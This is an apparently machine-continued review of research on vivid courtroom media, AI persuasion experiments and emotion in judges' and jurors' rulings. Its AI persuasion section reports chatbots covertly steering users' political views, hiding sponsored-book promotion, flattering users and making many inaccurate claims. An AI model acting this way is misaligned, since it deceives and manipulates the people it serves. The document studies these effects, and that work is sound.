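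In a 2018 meta-analysis, Grady and colleagues found that gruesome photographs led to slightly more guilty verdicts than neutral photographs did. Van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden (2025) report in *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt* that the effect was larger when the comparison group saw no pictures. The comparison with neutral photographs is the better test of gruesomeness because both groups see photographs. The larger figure combines the effect of gore with any effect of seeing an ordinary photograph.

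In 2017, Jessica Salerno tested whether gruesome photographs affect verdicts beyond a written description of the injuries. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone* describes how she presented a murder case online to 193 adults. All of them read about the injuries and saw neutral photographs, and some also saw gruesome photographs, either in colour or in black and white. Jacobs reports in *For Gruesome Crimes, Color Photos May Lead to Guilty Verdicts* that the colour photographs increased convictions by causing disgust, while the black-and-white ones did not. Salerno also ran a second experiment with 354 people.

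Colour can help a pathologist judge an injury, but it seldom helps a jury decide who caused it. Removing colour from the photographs should therefore have made little difference if jurors had been responding only to what the photographs revealed about the killing. Van Doorn and colleagues reviewed nine experiments that tested whether emotion explains the effect of gruesome evidence, and judged that only Salerno's had large enough samples. Disgust seemed to explain part of the effect and fear did not, while most tests of sadness and anger found no evidence that they explained it. The participants were students or survey panel members, apart from one group of schoolteachers.

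### Slow motion

Slow motion changes how a recording is presented without adding any frames. In 2016 Eugene Caruso and colleagues found that people judged a violent action to be more intentional when they watched it slowed down. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* describes their explanation, which is that viewers feel the person had more time to think than he really had. Slowing the replay does not change how long the attacker had to form an intention, so any increase in judged intent that comes from the apparent extra time is undue. But slow motion can also show details that viewers miss at full speed, such as where a hand was pointing, and they are right to take those into account.

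Two experiments with football officials differ on whether training protects against the effect of slow motion. In *The impact of video speed*, slow motion made referees more likely to choose a more severe sanction on a scale from no card to a red card, most clearly for high-impact tackles. *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video* reports no significant difference between slow motion and normal speed in how intentional elite officials judged an action to be. The results may be compatible, since a referee could send a player off because a slowed tackle looks more violent, without thinking it more deliberate.

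These officials are among the few participants in this research who had trained for the kind of decision they were making. Their training is narrow, though, and the second study's conclusion covers only elite officials. A juror who watches slowed footage of a shooting has no similar experience of judging intent from video, and professional judges have experience of a different kind.

### The brain-image effect

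The history of one well-known finding is a reason for caution about the rest. In 2008 David McCabe and Alan Castel reported three experiments in which people saw more scientific merit in cognitive research when a brain scan accompanied it. According to *Empirical neuroenchantment*, the comparison was with bar graphs and plain text. The result alarmed people who expected brain scans to become common in court. *Visual Attention and the Neuroimage Bias* mentions concern among scientists, legal scholars and policy makers that such images would give claims unearned credibility.

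Later studies largely failed to reproduce the effect, and *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* cites two reviews and several further studies that did not replicate it. Results with mock jurors are mixed, but some clearly go against the theory. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* describes an experiment in which a psychologist testified that the defendant had brain damage that made him impulsive, and showed an image with the damage highlighted. Neither verdicts nor sentences changed. In another experiment, scans presented with expert testimony had no effect on the sentence for burglary and assault.

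The finding was partly right, since a later meta-analysis of 60 experiments found that irrelevant neuroscience has a mild effect on people's judgments. But the effect was weaker for brain images than for neuroscience in words, and weaker for verdicts than for ratings of how satisfying an explanation was. Lawyers who worried about the pictures therefore had more reason to worry about the words. Later research could also weaken the findings on courtroom animation, because several of those studies are small too, although Kassin and Dunn's main result has held up in a test with a different crime and a different animation.

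### How large an effect is credible

When vivid and plain versions contain the same facts, the vivid version plausibly shifts attitudes by an average of about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. The lower figure comes from Wittenberg and colleagues' large experiments and the higher one from Blondé and Girandola's average excluding extreme results. Suppose half of all jurors would convict on the plain version and their views of the case follow a bell curve. A shift of this size would raise the proportion to between 54% and 58%. If 5% would convict on the plain version, the proportion would rise to about 7% at most. The effect on belief that an event took place may be somewhat larger, at about 0.25 standard deviations, though part of that could be justified trust in recordings.

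Rempel and Burke's result is equivalent to about 0.9 standard deviations, several times the size of these averages. Small samples may have inflated it, but there is also reason to expect animations to have a larger effect than photographs or vivid wording. An animation of a disputed event shows one side's answer to the question the jury has to decide, and it adds details that the testimony left open. Some of its effect therefore comes from those details rather than from vividness. A fairer comparison would write the same details into the transcript, although a lawyer who shows the animation in court benefits from both the added details and the vividness.

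Large effects are most believable when a display shows the disputed event itself, the audience can't check it against their own knowledge, and the other evidence is ambiguous. Work by Mark Alicke and others, cited by Van Doorn and colleagues, supports the last condition. In that work, people's emotions had little influence on their judgments of blame when the evidence of guilt was very strong, and more when it was unclear. Nearly all these experiments used students or online volunteers, so the estimates apply to jurors better than to judges, doctors or officials.

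## Fluent advocacy: what AI persuasion experiments found

The experiments on vivid media mostly used material that people had made without generative AI, so they can't show whether AI has made the problem worse. The evidence on fluent argument is more direct. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose champion-level debaters lost to AI by 4.6 points, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. In 18,978 text conversations, 6,923 online survey participants talked with human persuaders or AI models. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. Three of the experiments concerned UK policy proposals, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

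### AI against skilled humans

The researchers looked for humans who might win. They recruited 132 ordinary people from an online survey pool and 87 of the top performers from a four-round tournament they held with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues that everyone argued about and did about eight hours of paid research. The last group was 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations with members of the public. The best tournament winners, debaters and canvassers could each win up to £1,000.

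AI beat every group. The figures below are percentage points on the 100-point agreement scale, with 95% confidence intervals for AI's lead.

| Human persuaders | Effect relative to control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
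| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

These averages could hide a few unusually persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. (The method pulls extreme scores towards the average, but without that adjustment the researchers still found no sign that anyone reliably beat the AI.) Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

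Forty-three of the debaters received eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had changed people's minds, and look up what AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

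The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write at roughly their pace and length. In the same experiment, some AI models had to write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. The difference between these models and the debaters was 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). AI's lead therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time available, and there is no evidence that it argues better than a good debater sentence for sentence.

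The experiment put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. They couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, whereas a barrister arrives with a speech already written. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and a family doctor or a trusted adviser might do better. This suggests that AI's lead would be smaller elsewhere, but the experiment can't show how much smaller.

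A comparison with political advertising provides independent support. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on two American policy issues, in two experiments with a total of 19,145 participants. A video of a human advocate raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, and a text conversation with AI raised it by 20.3. The video lasted a minute at most, while the AI typically wrote more than 600 words and could answer objections, so the comparison is between two formats as well as between human and machine. Still, the margin by which plain text beat a professional video is notable because much of the worry about AI concerns pictures.

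### The number of claims

*Claim density* is the number of fact-checkable claims, accurate or not, that a persuader makes in a conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI at full speed made about 37 claims per conversation and constrained AI made about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation (R²) in how much they persuaded people, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Once the researchers took claim density into account, AI had no clear advantage over humans.

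These correlations are strong, but they come from a small number of averages, and the groups always differed in more than claim density. Constraining the AI made its messages shorter and slower as well as less packed with claims. One comparison also fits the theory badly. The published figures imply that the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet the constrained AI made more than twice as many and only tied with them. Humans may choose their claims better, or something else about the AI's messages may have counted against it.

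The idea that facts drive AI persuasion came from an earlier and larger project. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. They randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to information about the listener, which many people had feared most, added only about 0.4 points.

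The same instructions made the models less accurate. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The false claims may be a by-product of producing so many claims rather than what makes the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, they detected no increase in its persuasiveness. But this was a weak test, because the model's rate of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

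Chen, Kalla and Le reused the instructions to use facts and got a different result. The instructions made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT-5 less so, reducing its effect from about 20 percentage points to 11. Averaged over all the models, they made no clear difference. Conversations that relied heavily on named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, though citing sources heavily is not the same as making many claims. Conversations that urged people to do something, such as call a representative, were associated with much larger changes of mind. This association may be misleading, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative to someone who already seems to agree. Still, the results show that instructing models to use facts does not reliably make all of them more persuasive.

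### Being informed or following a cue

There may be nothing wrong with people changing their minds because they have learned relevant facts. But they may instead be treating the number of claims as a sign that the argument is strong.

Participants' ratings favour the first explanation. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they felt they had learned by about 12 points each on 100-point scales. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell only about half as much. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so length can't be the whole explanation.

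But inaccurate claims were as closely associated with participants' sense of having learned a lot as accurate claims were. The proportion of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05) to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. This is a serious problem, but it isn't quite undue influence, because a participant who believes a plausible falsehood, like a juror who trusts an invented DNA report, may have given it the weight that such statements usually deserve.

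Selecting only the facts that favour one side is harder to excuse. Suppose a company wants a licence for a chemical plant, and its AI gives an official 37 true facts that suggest the plant's filter is safe. If the neighbours had hired the same AI, it would have found about as many facts that suggest the filter is dangerous. The official would see a long list whether or not the filter is safe, so the list's length has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it is almost no evidence either way. Individual facts can still be strong evidence, such as a test result that a faulty filter would be very unlikely to produce. The official should give weight to those facts and very little to the number of other facts on the list.

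People in the experiments don't seem to discount in this way. In their second experiment, Chen, Kalla and Le had the chatbots argue against each participant's existing view, and this moved both supporters and opponents towards the other side. Participants may have made too little allowance for one-sidedness, or they may have underestimated the opposing case beforehand. We can't tell which from attitudes to the minimum wage, partly because people also disagree about values.

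A different experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could give some people ten strong claims about a question with a known answer and give others the same ten with twenty irrelevant ones mixed in. If the padded version persuaded people more, they would be responding to the number of claims.

### Stories, feelings and voices

In political conversations by text, emotional and personal approaches have so far done no better than facts. In 71% of the human conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied in 2026, the persuaders reported relying less on facts than on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and careful listening. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the others. The persuaders chose their own approach, so people who were bad at using facts may have turned to stories. The 2025 project avoided this problem by assigning approaches to AI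 at random. Two of those approaches did significantly worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which combines sympathetic questions with personal experiences.

An emotional argument may also make people worse at spotting flawed reasoning without winning them over. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had language models add emotional wording, imagery or a personal story to 200 short arguments that contained a logical fallacy, such as concluding that ferrets make good pets because many people own them. The models were meant to leave the logic unchanged, and in an earlier check they had done so in 89% of cases. Native English speakers from the US and UK then tried to identify the fallacy. With the emotional versions, their score on a standard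 measure of accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.56 to about 0.48, and the share of arguments they recognised as fallacious fell from 91% to 86%. They rated the emotional versions only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing.

These arguments were poor, and most received the lowest possible rating for convincingness, so emotion may not have been able to help them much. Participants reported no emotion for nearly half of the arguments. Inserting loaded words into the argument reduced accuracy about as much, on average, as adding a personal story, although it added much less text. A judge might notice and set aside an obvious appeal to pity, but loaded adjectives spread through a paragraph of reasoning are harder to set aside.

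Researchers know much less about AI that speaks. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied 616 UK participants. Some talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, while a control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI. The researchers told some versions of the model to hold one position or the other, but never told it to persuade. On a scale from 0 to 10, the version assigned "not far enough" moved people about 1.0 points in that direction, and the version assigned "too far" moved them about 0.4 points the other way. A version with no assigned position also moved people 0.4 points towards "not far enough", so an assistant can shift opinions without being asked to persuade. The study doesn't show whether the voice contributed, because no group had the same conversation in text.

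The model flattered or gave way to participants in most conversations. People found the flattering conversations more persuasive, but their opinions didn't change any more than in the others. Early research on vividness found the same gap between how persuasive a message seems and how much it persuades. This gap suggests that official decision makers' reports of whether an AI was charming are poor evidence of whether it influenced them.

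These findings don't rule out strong effects from emotional AI media. In the experiments, AI described suffering in words or discussed politics in a synthetic voice, but participants never saw the face of a person they had reason to grieve for.

### Actions and lasting change

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses after talking to an AI. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the proportion who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

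The versions of AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised them by 16.2 points. Emotional activation, which used vivid imagery and stories of injustice, got somewhat more signatures than facts did, and planning when and how to sign got more still. Combining all the techniques raised signatures most, by 23.7 points.

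The researchers compared so few versions that a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value of about 0.5, so they can't rule out a moderate relationship. Their explanation is still plausible, because convincing opponents is a different task from rousing supporters. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not already supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from people who had.

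The distinction between attitudes and actions may matter less for officials than for campaigners. Signing a petition requires willingness to take an extra step, but a judge has to rule anyway, and the ruling largely consists of stating a conclusion. The results on attitudes may be a better guide to verdicts than to votes or donations, though no experiment has tested this.

In the fourth of the 2026 experiments on human and AI persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by about 7p per person and the AI by about 21p. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, so in this case one kind of information did produce action.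 However, the stakes were very low, and people may be more careful when a decision involves a hundred pounds or another person's liberty.

Most of the change in attitudes faded. In September 2026 the researchers went back to 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later. In the 2025 project, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month.

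A ruling stays in force even after the persuasion that influenced it wears off. If a judge sentences someone on the afternoon of the hearing, the immediate effect is the one that matters, and the defendant will still be in prison when the judge's view has returned to what it was. The fading of persuasion gives more protection when a decision maker waits for weeks and then goes back to the evidence, although that evidence would normally include the AI's submission.

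### Persuasion that people did not ask for

All these participants had agreed to a conversation in which an AI argued with them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested AI persuasion in ordinary use. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they secretly changed the chatbot's instructions for some of the voters. For the next eight weeks, it argued against each of these voters' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject naturally.

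The covert campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. At the end, some people who had used the ordinary chatbot had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a basic income, the covert campaign would have shifted about 1% of votes and the open conversation about 21%.

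The main obstacle was that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never saw a mention. Rarity can't fully explain the weak result, because the effect was still only 0.068 after the researchers adjusted for who had received the arguments, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than others. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open condition, and a passing remark seems to influence people much less than a sustained argument. The persuasion was also not fully covert, since users rated this chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

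Hidden influence can work much better when people decide during the conversation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep. Unknown to most of them, the researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored". With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot was instructed to push the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one. When it was also instructed to hide this, 40.7% did, and fewer than 15% of participants reported noticing any bias.

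The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no better on average than the rest, and their quality doesn't explain most of this shift. Choosing one novel over another also matters little. People probably had weak preferences among hundreds of books, whereas they already had some opinion about basic income before the chatbot said anything. The nearest equivalent among officials would be someone who asks an AI for a shortlist, with no favourite in mind, and picks from it.

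### How much of this carries over to officials

The strong form of premise 2 is true for text conversations with members of the public: AI is more persuasive than skilled humans, mainly because it produces more argument in the same time. In the study of basic income, an open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, roughly two to four times the plausible effect of vividness. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the comparison group for the conversation heard no argument, so part of the conversation's effect is the ordinary effect of hearing new facts.

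These experiments included no judges, jurors on a case or officials making decisions. Trials of AI advice with clinicians are a separate body of work. In one respect, official settings make persuasion easier for AI than ordinary life does. Velez and colleagues found that a persuader's hardest task is to get a sustained hearing. Courts give every party one, because judges have to read the submissions and jurors can't leave the room, and committees set aside time for witnesses.

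Expertise, on the other hand, should reduce AI's advantage. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. That difference is modest, but a tax judge knows more about tax law than almost any survey participant. Real expertise might shrink the lead much further, or an expert might see the relevance of more of the 37 claims and so find them more persuasive. Judges also regularly decide cases that depend on medicine or engineering, about which they may know no more than a well-read member of the public.

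Many courts also limit the advantage of speed by capping the length of written arguments and the time for speaking, which has some of the effect of forcing AI to write like a debater. Spoken argument before a judge might also suit humans better than text does, though this is untested. Many public consultations have no such limits, so an agency may have to deal with thousands of pages that somebody produced in an afternoon.

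Existing tests of persuasiveness can't predict which models are most likely to sway a court. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published automated tests on the same fifteen models, and seven different models came first on at least one test. Some models scored badly because they refused to manipulate anyone. Their scores don't measure their ability to persuade, and they might still write an excellent closing speech.

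The most important difference is probably that no second advocate replied in these experiments before participants gave their answers. A lawyer for the other side can point out false claims, which participants were very bad at noticing for themselves. But checking a claim usually takes longer than making one, and a lawyer with an hour to prepare can't investigate 37 of them. If both sides have AI, they may be able to keep up with each other's claims. A judge is closest to the position of a survey participant when one side has an AI and the other has no lawyer.

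## Emotion in the judgments of judges and jurors

American judges usually deny that their feelings about a litigant affect their rulings. Before she joined the Supreme Court, Elena Kagan told senators that even in very close cases "it's law all the way down". Researchers have tested such claims on about 2,000 sitting judges, and the results mostly contradict them. The experiments varied what judges learned about a case to see how well they set aside information that shouldn't count. They didn't vary how vividly the information was presented, so they don't show whether a video would move a judge more than a transcript.

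### Sympathetic and unsympathetic litigants

Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, gave hypothetical cases about a page long to more than 1,800 American and Canadian judges at training conferences. Each judge read one randomly chosen version of a case. All versions of a case raised the same legal question, but some had a more sympathetic litigant. The table shows how often judges ruled for the litigant in five of the six cases.

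| Legal question (number of judges) | Less sympathetic litigant | More sympathetic litigant |
|---|---|---|
| Is pasting a false visa into a real passport forgery of an identity card? (508) | Drug cartel's hired killer: 40% | Father trying to pay for his daughter's liver transplant: 56% |
| Does a doctor's affidavit obtained after arrest excuse marijuana possession? (138) | Teenager on probation, with mild seizures: 54% | Accountant dying of bone cancer: 84% |
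| May a jail strip-search everyone it admits? (231) | Armed robber: 50% | Student arrested at a protest: 84% |
| Should bankruptcy cancel a card debt that the debtor could not expect to repay? (201) | Spent it on a beach holiday: 32% | Spent it caring for a sick mother: 52% |
| Was a random drug test of a ferry-terminal worker lawful? (366) | Had heroin: 45% | Had marijuana: 56% |

The strip-search percentages are for plaintiffs who sued alone. In the sixth case, 391 state judges set punitive damages against a man who had poisoned a swimmer by dumping chemicals in a lake. The median award was $1 million if the defendant lived in the judge's state and $1.5 million if he came from a neighbouring one.

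Most of these differences are undue. The forger's reason for travelling has no bearing on whether a statute covers a false visa in a real passport. The bankruptcy case is less clear because, as Wistrich and colleagues concede, judges might reasonably have thought the caring daughter or son less likely to have borrowed while planning to go bankrupt. The researchers also didn't measure sympathy. In the drug-test case, where the difference was only borderline significant, some judges may instead have worried about freeing a heroin dealer. That worry is equally irrelevant to whether the test was lawful, but it isn't quite a feeling about the defendant.

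Ninety-six federal judges received the visa case as a sentencing problem, which gave them a legitimate way to act on their feelings about the defendant. They sentenced the killer to about two and a half months more than the father. But they also ruled more often that the killer had committed forgery (63%, compared with 49% for the father). That gap could be due to chance in so small a group, although it is close to the 16-point gap among all 508 judges. If it is real, letting judges act on emotion in the sentence doesn't keep it from influencing their ruling on forgery.

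In all six cases, a judge could defend either answer. Wistrich and colleagues conclude that judges follow the law when it is clear and that feelings influence them when it isn't. Contested trials contain many unclear questions. Terry Maroney accepts that the experiments are strong evidence that liking or disliking a litigant can sway a ruling. But Maroney's *Why Choose?* calls the choice between heart and head false and points out that simple liking is only a small part of judicial emotion. The experiments don't show what happens when a judge is angry or grieving for good reason.

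### Information that judges should ignore

A judge usually has to watch a video before deciding whether to exclude it. In a jury trial, the jurors never see an excluded video, but a judge deciding a case without a jury has to set aside what they have already seen.

*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) reports experiments with 265 American judges. In one, the judges set pain and suffering damages for a teacher who had lost his right arm after being hit by a truck. Some of them learned that he had demanded $10 million during settlement talks, and were reminded that the law barred them from considering those talks. They still awarded $2.2 million on average, compared with $808,000 from judges who hadn't heard a figure. In a second comparison, a demand for only $175,000 reduced the average award from about $1.4 million to $612,000. A few large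 awards inflate these averages. The whole distribution shifted, but the median moved less, from $700,000 to $1 million in the first comparison.

The judges also failed to disregard a client's private conversation with a lawyer, an alleged rape victim's sexual history, a plaintiff's old convictions, and information that prosecutors had promised not to use at sentencing. In some of these cases the judges had themselves ruled the information inadmissible.

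Judges did better in two situations. When they had to decide whether the police had good enough grounds for a search, knowing what the search had found didn't sway them. They also ignored a confession that police had obtained after the suspect asked for a lawyer. A blog post, *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), gives conviction rates of 17.7% among judges who had not heard the confession and 20.7% among those who had, but with about 50 judges in each group, the true difference could be 15 points or more. In later work that Wistrich and colleagues cite, judges found it harder to disregard an unlawful confession to murder than one to robbery, so they may be least able to ignore a confession in the cases that arouse the most feeling.

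Jurors have similar trouble disregarding inadmissible evidence. A meta-analysis of 48 studies found that such evidence still affected mock jurors' verdicts after a judge told them to ignore it. According to Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, the remaining effect was small but robust. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, instructions worked less well if the judge gave no reason or said only that the evidence had been obtained illegally. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* notes that appeals courts nonetheless treat such instructions as a sufficient safeguard.

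Few researchers have given judges and lay people the same test. Landsman and Rakos did, using inadmissible evidence that a defendant had made repairs after an accident. Wistrich and colleagues report that the evidence influenced judges about as much as it influenced adults eligible for jury service. They consider the result preliminary, partly because the judges hadn't made the ruling themselves. Landsman and Rakos's experiment is still the most direct evidence here for premise 3, since the other experiments show that judges are susceptible but don't compare them with anyone else.

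### A war-crimes appeal and a car accident

One-page cases leave out most of what a judge normally reads. Two experiments with federal judges used fuller files and reached apparently conflicting results.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn (2016) in which 31 judges had up to an hour to decide an appeal based on a real war-crimes case. The judges received briefs, a statute, a precedent and a long trial judgment. The legal issue was whether someone who supplies an army must have directed the help specifically at its crimes to be guilty of aiding them. The precedent supported the conviction for half the judges and undermined it for the other half. The defendant was either a remorseful man who had worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the court.

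Judges were 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unrepentant defendant (95% confidence interval: 8 to 61). The precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions. When 91 law students later decided the same case, they followed the precedent, and sympathy barely affected them. If legal experience protects people from irrelevant feelings, sympathy should have affected the judges less than the students. Perhaps experienced judges are more confident about reaching the result they think just.

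The remorseful defendant was a Croat and the unrepentant one a Serb, so attitudes to the two sides in the war may have contributed to the result. Posner and Saran add that a judge could treat remorse as a sign that the defendant had lacked criminal intent. Three of the 31 judges also voted to reverse after writing explanations that supported the conviction, which is a lot of apparent mistakes for such a small sample.

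*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes the second experiment, by Klerman and Spamann (2024), which involved an ordinary car accident. Sixty-one federal judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a badly injured passenger's claim against the driver, her friend. Under Nebraska law she would receive $750,000 for pain, disfigurement and similar losses, while Kansas capped such damages at $250,000. Klerman and Spamann varied the rule for choosing between the states' laws, the place of the accident, and whether the passenger or the driver was more sympathetic.

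Sympathy had no statistically significant effect, but this result is only weak evidence that sympathy has no effect. The published figures imply that judges chose the cap about a quarter of the time when the passenger was more sympathetic and a little under half the time when the driver was. This 21-point difference is in the direction expected if sympathy mattered, and its interval, from −9 to 52 points, is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the war-crimes case.

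Differences in design could explain a smaller effect in the second case. The war-crimes judges considered one man's character and decided whether he would remain a convicted war criminal, while the accident judges compared two private people in a dispute about money. Every version of the accident case also included a gruesome description of the passenger's injuries, which may have mattered more than whether she was likeable. Judges refused to apply the cap 69% of the time, though by the researchers' reading of the law they should have refused 54% of the time. Posner and Saran distinguish this tendency from sympathy, since a judge may believe on principle that even an unpleasant victim deserves full compensation. The experiment had no version with milder injuries, so it can't show whether the judges were acting on principle or reacting to the description.

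By the researchers' standard, the judges followed the law only 52% of the time. Posner and Saran gave the same documents 200 times to the language model GPT-5, and it reached the expected answer every time, so the documents are unlikely to have been too confusing to support a consistent answer. The judges who departed from that answer may still have been right, because one of the two rules was a flexible standard that arguably allowed either result.

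### Victim impact statements

In the visa and marijuana cases, sympathy was irrelevant to the legal question, but a sentencing court is supposed to consider harm. A *victim impact statement* describes the harm a crime did to the victim and the family. The US Supreme Court has twice considered whether a jury deciding whether to impose the death penalty may hear one.

In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), the jury heard a statement based on interviews with the family of an elderly couple whom John Booth had murdered. The Court ruled by five votes to four that such statements violated the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments. Justice Lewis Powell argued for the majority that a killer often knows nothing about the victim's family, so their grief may have little to do with how blameworthy he is. Powell also thought that a death sentence should not depend on whether the victim left behind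 articulate relatives, and that a defendant could hardly challenge the relatives' account without making the victim's character an issue.

The Court reversed itself four years later in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), by six votes to three. Pervis Payne had killed a young mother and her small daughter, and the grandmother testified that the surviving son cried for his mother. Chief Justice William Rehnquist replied to *Booth* that the law has always punished people partly for the harm they cause. A robber who kills a guard faces a heavier penalty than one whose gun misfires, although both are equally wicked. Rehnquist also thought it unfair to let a defendant present almost any evidence in his favour while the victim remained a faceless stranger. The ruling left in place *Booth*'s ban on relatives' opinions about the defendant and the proper sentence, and a court can still intervene if the testimony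 makes a trial fundamentally unfair.

The disagreement is about whether punishment should depend only on what an offender chose or also on what resulted, and no experiment can settle that. Rehnquist's argument makes information about harm relevant, but it doesn't address Powell's concern about articulate relatives. To test that concern, researchers have to separate a statement's content from how emotionally someone delivers it.

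In *A Heavy Thumb on the Scale* (2011), Raymond Paternoster and Jerome Deise showed potential jurors a video of a real death-penalty hearing, with or without testimony from the victim's family. Those who saw the testimony were more likely to choose a death sentence, and their sympathy for the victim and family seemed to explain part of the difference. But the other group missed both the information in the testimony and its emotion, so either could have caused the effect.

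In *Victim Impact Testimony and Juror Judgments* (2002), Bryan Myers and colleagues independently varied how severe the family's suffering was and how emotional the witness appeared. Mock jurors gave harsher sentences when the suffering was worse, but the witness's demeanour made no detectable difference. This suggests that people respond mainly to the harm described, as the Court in *Payne* intended.

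The kind of emotion may matter more than its intensity. In a 2017 experiment, Narina Nuñez and colleagues found that an angry victim impact statement made mock jurors more likely to choose the death penalty, while a sad one did not. Anger's link with shallow thinking and certainty could explain this, though angry people also tend to say different things from sad people. None of these three experiments used a forgiving statement like the one in the Arizona AI video, and their participants were all lay people rather than judges.

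### How well the protections work

Of the courts' protections against improper influence, judges tend to stress the duty to give reasons. In the war-crimes experiment, each judge wrote a short explanation. None mentioned sympathy, which had apparently affected the result, and 61% cited precedent, which had not. Wistrich and colleagues think judges in this position are usually sincere, and that they look for legal arguments and find those for the more likeable side more convincing without noticing why. A duty to give reasons should still prevent decisions that no respectable argument supports, but it prevents much less in close cases, where both sides have respectable arguments.

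Thinking about the other people a ruling would affect may help more. Some judges in the strip-search case read that the plaintiff was suing on behalf of everyone the jail had searched. With that information, the student's advantage over the robber fell from 34 points to 14, apparently because the judges considered those other people. The evidence that the advantage really shrank is borderline, but a judge could easily try this by asking whether the ruling would be the same for a less appealing litigant.

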